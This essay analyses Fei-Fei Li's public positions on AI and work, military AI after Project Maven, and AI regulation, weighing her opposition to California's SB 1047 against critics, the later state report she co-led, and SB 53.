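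The American and French findings, if AI is behind them, complicate the choice between augmenting workers and replacing them. A senior programmer with an AI assistant may finish the routine work that once went to a trainee, so the company doesn't hire a trainee, though it dismisses nobody. The same software has then augmented one person and replaced another, and a survey of the staff would show only the augmentation.

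Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist who led AI work at Google, gave a hopeful view of AI's effect on work on a podcast that August. According to 网易's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), a Chinese summary of the podcast, he estimates that AI will do 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in a job and make the rest, such as judgement and responsibility, more valuable. He concedes that it is getting harder for new graduates to enter the workforce. This is a serious concession because people usually develop judgement by first spending years on the duller tasks.

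In 2019, Li's remedy was lifelong learning and retraining. This suits the teachers she worries about, who have jobs and need to adapt, better than it suits a 22-year-old graduate who has just finished training and needs a first job. The evidence supports her warning about shared prosperity better than her objection to the word "replace".

### Project Maven

Dignity and agency are harder to protect in war, a problem Li faced at Google, where her division administered the company's part of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. Google described the work as "low-res object identification using AI" and said its overarching intent was to save lives. Many employees remained concerned because the military could use the results to choose targets for drone strikes. About 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would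 ever build warfare technology, and several resigned.

Then someone leaked Li's emails to the New York Times. Gioino recounts that Li supported the contract but wrote that colleagues should avoid mentioning or even implying AI in the public announcement "at ALL COSTS", because weaponized AI was probably among the most "sensitized" topics in the field. She told the newspaper that working on anything she believed would weaponize AI was "deeply against my principles". Google did not renew the contract.

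The email is hard to defend by Li's own standard. She says that people must keep agency over AI, which they can't do if they don't know where companies are using it. Leaving AI out of the announcement would have let Google avoid an argument that its staff and the public had a right to have.

Hempel's 2018 account of the affair is sympathetic. She doesn't quote the emails, but writes that they "looked as if" Li was trying to help the company avoid embarrassment. She notes that Li was not directly involved in the deal, and writes that the episode seemed confusing because Li was known as someone who "embodied ethics". Her most useful detail is that Li had considered the technology "fairly innocuous" and hadn't expected a staff revolt. This fits the email only if Li expected trouble from outside the company and not from her colleagues.

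Hempel also gives the story a hopeful ending. Li was preparing to leave Google but stayed to help write public guidelines, which included a promise to avoid technology that could facilitate harm to people. She called the day they came out one of her happiest of the year. Li told Hempel that the uproar "wasn't exactly" about what Maven was but about the moment, when people in Silicon Valley were waking up to their responsibility. Her explanation has some merit, but it also shifts attention away from the contract, and the employees who resigned had objected to Maven itself.

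Gioino, writing in Fortune eight years later, quotes the emails alongside the statement of principle to show how poorly they match. She isn't hostile to Li, and writes that few people have more standing to comment on military AI. The guidelines Li was so happy about depended on Google's continued support. Gioino reports that the company removed its pledge to avoid weapons applications in 2025, and that in spring 2026 some of its employees were again asking the chief executive to refuse classified military work.

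### Li's answer to Walter Isaacson

Li's appearance on *The Builders with Walter Isaacson*, released on 1 December 2026, two weeks after she became AMD's chief scientist, prompted Gioino's article. Isaacson, the biographer of Elon Musk and Leonardo da Vinci, had raised his own worries about agency the previous month. In the EconTalk podcast *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), he feared that AI's builders were putting their talent into autonomous agents that leave humans out of the loop.

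He asked Li about drones and autonomous weapons in conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Iran. She replied that it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that militaries will not use the tools people build. She said people had fought with stones, knives, fire, gunpowder and aeroplanes, and added, "I believe it will be using AI."

This prediction is a safe one, given the weapons Isaacson had just mentioned, but it leaves open most decisions about military use. Armies adopted chemistry, for example, but governments later banned chemical weapons. Li had told Bloomberg two months earlier that people hold the power over technology and must stay in control of it. If so, they can also decide which military uses to allow.

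Isaacson then brought up Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who argues that technology firms should work with the military. He asked Li whether she thought the danger was the military use of AI or tech people who want to withdraw from national security work. Li called it "a very, very thorny issue" and said, "I don't think there is a singular answer." She said people sometimes need AI "to defend peace" and sometimes need to control it "so we don't actually hurt people unnecessarily".

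Li's refusal to choose is reasonable, because someone could sensibly fear both of the dangers Isaacson offered her. But it is odd that she didn't use her own ideas about agency and dignity. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person making that particular decision, which looks like a plain case of giving up agency. Many opponents of such weapons also appeal to dignity, arguing that nobody should die because of a calculation that no person weighed. Li's reply is about limiting harm, which is also important, but a very accurate weapon could meet her condition with nobody deciding whom it kills.

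### Has she changed her mind?

Gioino calls the comments "a shift", which is a reasonable reading. In 2018 Li said that working on weaponized AI was against her principles, and she helped write a promise that Google would avoid facilitating harm. In 2026 she said that war would use AI, and she would not say that technology firms should keep out of it. In her remark about defending peace, she went beyond prediction and granted that military AI is sometimes necessary. She had an easy opportunity to repeat her 2018 principle and did not, which suggests she may no longer hold it as firmly.

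On the other hand, predicting a use does not mean endorsing it. Li's 2018 statement was about what she would work on, and her remark about stones and gunpowder was about what armies will do, so both can be true. The 2018 statement also covered only projects that she herself thought would weaponize AI. She had considered Maven "fairly innocuous", so the statement apparently didn't cover it. She was never opposed to all military work, or she would not have backed the deal.

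The second case is stronger. A real reversal would require her to have once rejected military AI altogether, and the emails are good evidence that she hadn't. Her emphasis has shifted from her principles, which she talked about under pressure in 2018, to history and "the messy reality" in 2026. Her answer about Luckey leaves open whether she would still turn down a project she considered a weapon.

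## Regulation based on "science, not science fiction"

In February 2025, Li gave the opening keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where she urged heads of state, ministers, executives and researchers to govern AI pragmatically. "We should lead with science, not science fiction," she said afterwards in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), repeating the message of her Financial Times piece that month.

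### What the slogan includes

Four separate claims make up her position:

- Rules should rest on evidence about what AI can do. Li told Stanford HAI that governments must first understand the facts, which starts with educating themselves.
- Rules should address uses more than research. On *Firing Line* in May 2025, she said she wanted governments to encourage "upstream" scientific discovery and put guardrails around the technology as it gets closer to consumers.
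- Rules should protect open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and the universities that depend on them. She argued this in 2024 in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, an op-ed for Fortune.
- Governments should spend money as well as make rules. In December 2024 Li urged the UN Security Council to treat AI as "a strategic asset to invest in".

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Many people, for example, want both more public research and strict rules for the largest models.

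Margaret Hoover, the host of *Firing Line*, asked Li for an example of the wrong way to govern AI. Li said it was to start with hyperbole, such as the belief that AI will end humanity or the belief that nothing can go wrong with it. So "science, not science fiction" rules out existential risk as a starting point for policy, which fits her view that present harms should come first. It also rules out starting from the expectation that AI will fix everything.

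Rob Reich, a Stanford HAI colleague of Li's who was also in Paris, drew the line between science and science fiction differently. He agreed that worries about AI consciousness and free will were science fiction, but he thought the summit had made safety an afterthought, and he called dismissing safety for the sake of speed "a dangerous myopia". Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Reich and Vance could both have used Li's slogan, so it settles little until someone applies it to an actual law.

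### What SB 1047 would have required

An example was SB 1047, a California bill introduced the year before by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Lovely (2024) noted in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that the bill also set a computing threshold higher than any known model had reached.

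Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The state's attorney general would have had access to the full safety plan and could have sued a negligent developer.

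The bill also covered fine-tuning, in which someone adapts another developer's model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer stayed responsible for a version that someone else had spent less than $10 million fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning exceeded both that sum and a computing threshold, responsibility passed to whoever did it.

### The op-ed and its critics

Li's op-ed appeared on 6 August 2024, while the bill was before the state Assembly. She called the bill well-meaning but predicted it would harm the public sector, universities and "little tech".

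Her first objection was that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold its original developer liable too. She wrote that no developer could predict every use, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, "Dear Fei-Fei", that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters, such as large cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and not the prediction of every use. He added that companies able to spend $100 million on training were not "little-tech".

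Marcus is right about the budding coders, but Li had a better case on cheap fine-tuning, since a developer could add careful safeguards and still be responsible after a stranger removed them. She was also criticising a harsher bill than the one that passed. The August version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophe, and even Anthropic, the large developer closest to supporting the bill, objected to enforcement before any harm occurred. The final version required "reasonable care", according to Inside Global Tech's summary.

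Li's second objection was that a mandatory "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because people would hesitate to build on programs that someone else could delete. This objection was mostly mistaken. Wiener told Lovely that he had never meant the shutdown rule to apply to open models, and he amended the bill to make that clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise describes a duty to turn off only the models developers "directly control".

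But the bill would still have been a problem for open models. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that developers will stop releasing their models if they are liable for what strangers do with them. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the company can't withdraw it as it could a model run on its own computers. It would therefore have to be surer of an open model before releasing it, and might decide not to release it at all.

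Yoshua Bengio (2024), who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, more or less accepted this in his Fortune reply to Li. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models far more advanced than today's, and he thought that was a good thing. He cited an open model that people were using to generate child pornography at a massive scale, against its developer's terms of use, and pointed out that nobody could take it back. Both sides therefore expected the bill to make some powerful open models harder to release, but they disagreed about whether the loss to research was worth it.

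Li's worry for universities depends on that question, because students learn by studying models that companies have released. She also granted that academic models fell below the threshold, but said that fairer public funding might raise them above it. This argument was weaker, because a university with $100 million to train one model could surely afford to write a safety plan for it.

The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster with cheap access for researchers and startups, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Li has long complained that universities lack computing power. In the op-ed, she called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment" but did not mention CalCompute.

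### Rules for uses or rules for models

Li was most alarmed that SB 1047 ignored bias and deepfakes and regulated models by their cost and computing power. The first complaint is accurate but proves little, since a law against one danger doesn't prevent a law against another. The second raises a serious question about whether to regulate AI by what people use it for or by how powerful it is.

She explained her preference on *Firing Line* with two comparisons. The Food and Drug Administration protects patients and could update its rules as AI enters medicine. When early cars killed people, governments responded with seat belts and speed limits but let Ford and General Motors keep making cars.

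This approach works well when a product has a known use and a regulator already oversees it. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and some, such as cyberattacks, won't be submitted to a regulator for approval. The company that trained the model may be the only one able to notice the danger beforehand.

The FDA is also an awkward example for an opponent of SB 1047. A drug company must convince the agency that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under SB 1047, developers would have assessed their own models and needed no licence. Bengio and Marcus both cited pharmaceuticals to argue that AI should undergo at least some safety testing.

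### World Labs' investors

Lovely, writing in The Nation nine days after the op-ed, accused Li of repeating the talking points of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm led the campaign against SB 1047 and had invested in World Labs, "context that didn't make it into Fortune", he wrote.

Andreessen Horowitz's backing of Li's new company was public three months before the op-ed, when *The 'godmother' of AI is getting into the startup game* (Goldman, 2024) relayed a Reuters report of it on 6 May 2024. In July, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the company, World Labs, had raised about $100 million and was worth more than $1 billion. By the end of September it had raised $230 million. Verdict named Martin Casado, one of the bill's loudest opponents, and Sarah Wang, both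 of Andreessen Horowitz, among the investors who led the funding.

Goldman's article ran in Fortune's newsletter, so the magazine had told some of its readers about the tie. But the op-ed introduced Li only as a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI", and neither she nor the magazine mentioned World Labs or its investors. By contrast, Fortune added a note to Bengio's reply disclosing that Wiener's office had facilitated it.

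That omission was a fault, whoever was responsible, but it is weak evidence that the firm shaped her opinion. Li had asked President Biden for public research money in 2023, before she had a company. The bill itself posed little threat to World Labs, which had raised about $100 million in total and so could hardly have spent more than that on one model. Lofgren made similar objections about open models, though Lovely notes that Lofgren had taken large donations from the tech industry. Marcus thought Li had the bill wrong but was sure she had written in good faith.

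Li's op-ed mattered in Washington. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged a veto, and that Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", sided with Li. Readers needed to know about the investor because an argument carries more weight when it comes from a Stanford professor than when it comes from an investor.

Casado later said something similar about himself. At a conference that December, he admitted that he was biased as a venture capitalist (Fortune, 2024). "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said, adding that he had driven it on SB 1047. He hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers from then on. Li is both an academic and a technologist, but she was also running a company his firm had invested in.

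### The veto and the California report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", which is close to Li's view that rules should address how AI is used. But in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading.

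Newsom asked Li to help lead that work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Wiener called the veto a setback for anyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed the veto on an industry pressure campaign. Supporters of the bill could reasonably have expected very little from a group co-led by one of its best-known opponents.

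The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, was tougher than that. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state can let them choose their safety methods, but it should make them disclose enough for others to check. The group wanted developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models.

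The group argued that policymakers can act on good predictions of harms that nobody has yet observed, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The group was unsure whether people who warn of the most extreme AI risks are right, but wrote that if they are, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences. It also cited tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public.

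This fits the Paris slogan if "science" includes prediction from theory, experiments and simulations, as it should, since physics and climate science rely on such predictions. But then a policymaker can't dismiss a danger as science fiction just because it hasn't happened, and has to ask how good the prediction is. The prediction of extinction by AI may still be too weak. Li had talked about extinction as hyperbole, while the report she co-led treated extreme risk as an open question with high stakes. The report's position is more careful and more useful to a legislator.

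### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The group did not endorse any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener used its findings for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. While promoting the bill, Wiener's office said it would turn voluntary safety commitments that companies had already made into law. Bengio had made the same argument for SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
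| Main targets | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Barred if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No equivalent bar |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No equivalent duty |
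| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the state's emergency services office |
| Public computing | CalCompute | Plans for CalCompute |

SB 53 addresses several of Li's objections to SB 1047. Its revenue threshold protects startups and universities, and it doesn't require a kill switch. But it still covers models based on their size and puts duties on the companies that train them, regardless of how the models are used. It also doesn't address bias or deepfakes. If those were good reasons to reject SB 1047, they would count against SB 53 too, even though it grew partly out of a report Li co-led.

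The most important difference is that SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing dangerous models, while SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, the state can fault a developer for hiding its safety plan or failing to follow it, but a company that discloses a weak plan and follows it may be within the law.

### When the evidence comes too late

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to demanding strong evidence before regulating. Companies control access to their models and fund much of the research on them, so evidence of harm may be slow to appear even when the harm is real. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. The paper therefore urges governments to pass rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document their risks and report incidents.

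The California Assembly committee quotes a more neutral description of the problem. Acting early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible" if AI's abilities suddenly advance.

Li and nineteen other researchers set out their approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They argue that policy should be informed by evidence and should help produce it faster. They say governments could encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety, monitor harm afterwards and protect independent researchers. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author, had made a similar case at the conference with Casado. She said American lawmakers had considered 120 federal AI proposals in a year and about 600 more in the states, many of them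 rushed.

This largely answers Casper and his colleagues, because both groups want laws that make companies reveal what they know. A policy of gathering evidence works best for harms that build up gradually, such as biased hiring software or addictive chatbots, because regulators can look at the first cases and tighten the rules. It works much less well if the first clear evidence is a disaster. Suppose a company's tests provide some evidence, but not proof, that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Disclosure would inform the government of the risk, but somebody would still have to decide whether the company may release the model. SB 1047 provided a way to decide, though perhaps a clumsy one, and a policy of gathering evidence does not.

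Li hasn't said in these debates how much evidence would be enough to stop a release. Without such a standard, people can always cite "science, not science fiction" as a reason to wait for another study.

### Public money and corporate power

Li is most consistent on public funding. She told Hoover that the ideal is a relay race in which universities and government do the basic research, then hand it to industry, and eventually everyone benefits. She said universities now lack chips, data and people, and that she had been warning about this for almost ten years.

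In June 2026, Li told Scientific American that America still had the world's healthiest system for innovation, but that federal investment in science had not increased for many years. She said computing power, data and talent were rapidly "being concentrated in private sectors". In a 2024 Washington Post interview that Goldman quotes, she had explained that this worried her because industry develops technology for profit, whereas public-sector AI aims at "creating public goods".

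Public money would help with part of the problem by letting universities study questions that companies have no reason to fund and train students who haven't already accepted jobs. Universities could also test companies' models independently, which "trust but verify" depends on. At the UN, Li praised the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power and government data, and called for similar efforts worldwide.

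The relay race also has a drawback as an answer to corporate power, because industry always ends up with the baton. For example, Li built ImageNet at universities and gave it away, and it helped start a boom that made a few companies far more powerful. More public research could repeat that on a larger scale, since the firms with the most chips are best placed to use whatever universities discover. Many of the students would probably go to work for those firms.

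Even with more funding, researchers can't get access to a model that a company keeps private unless the company permits it or a law requires it. A better-funded university also has no say in what a company releases. If Li wants the public to have power over AI companies as well as knowledge about them, she needs rules that bind the companies, and some of those rules would probably closely resemble the ones she opposed in 2024.
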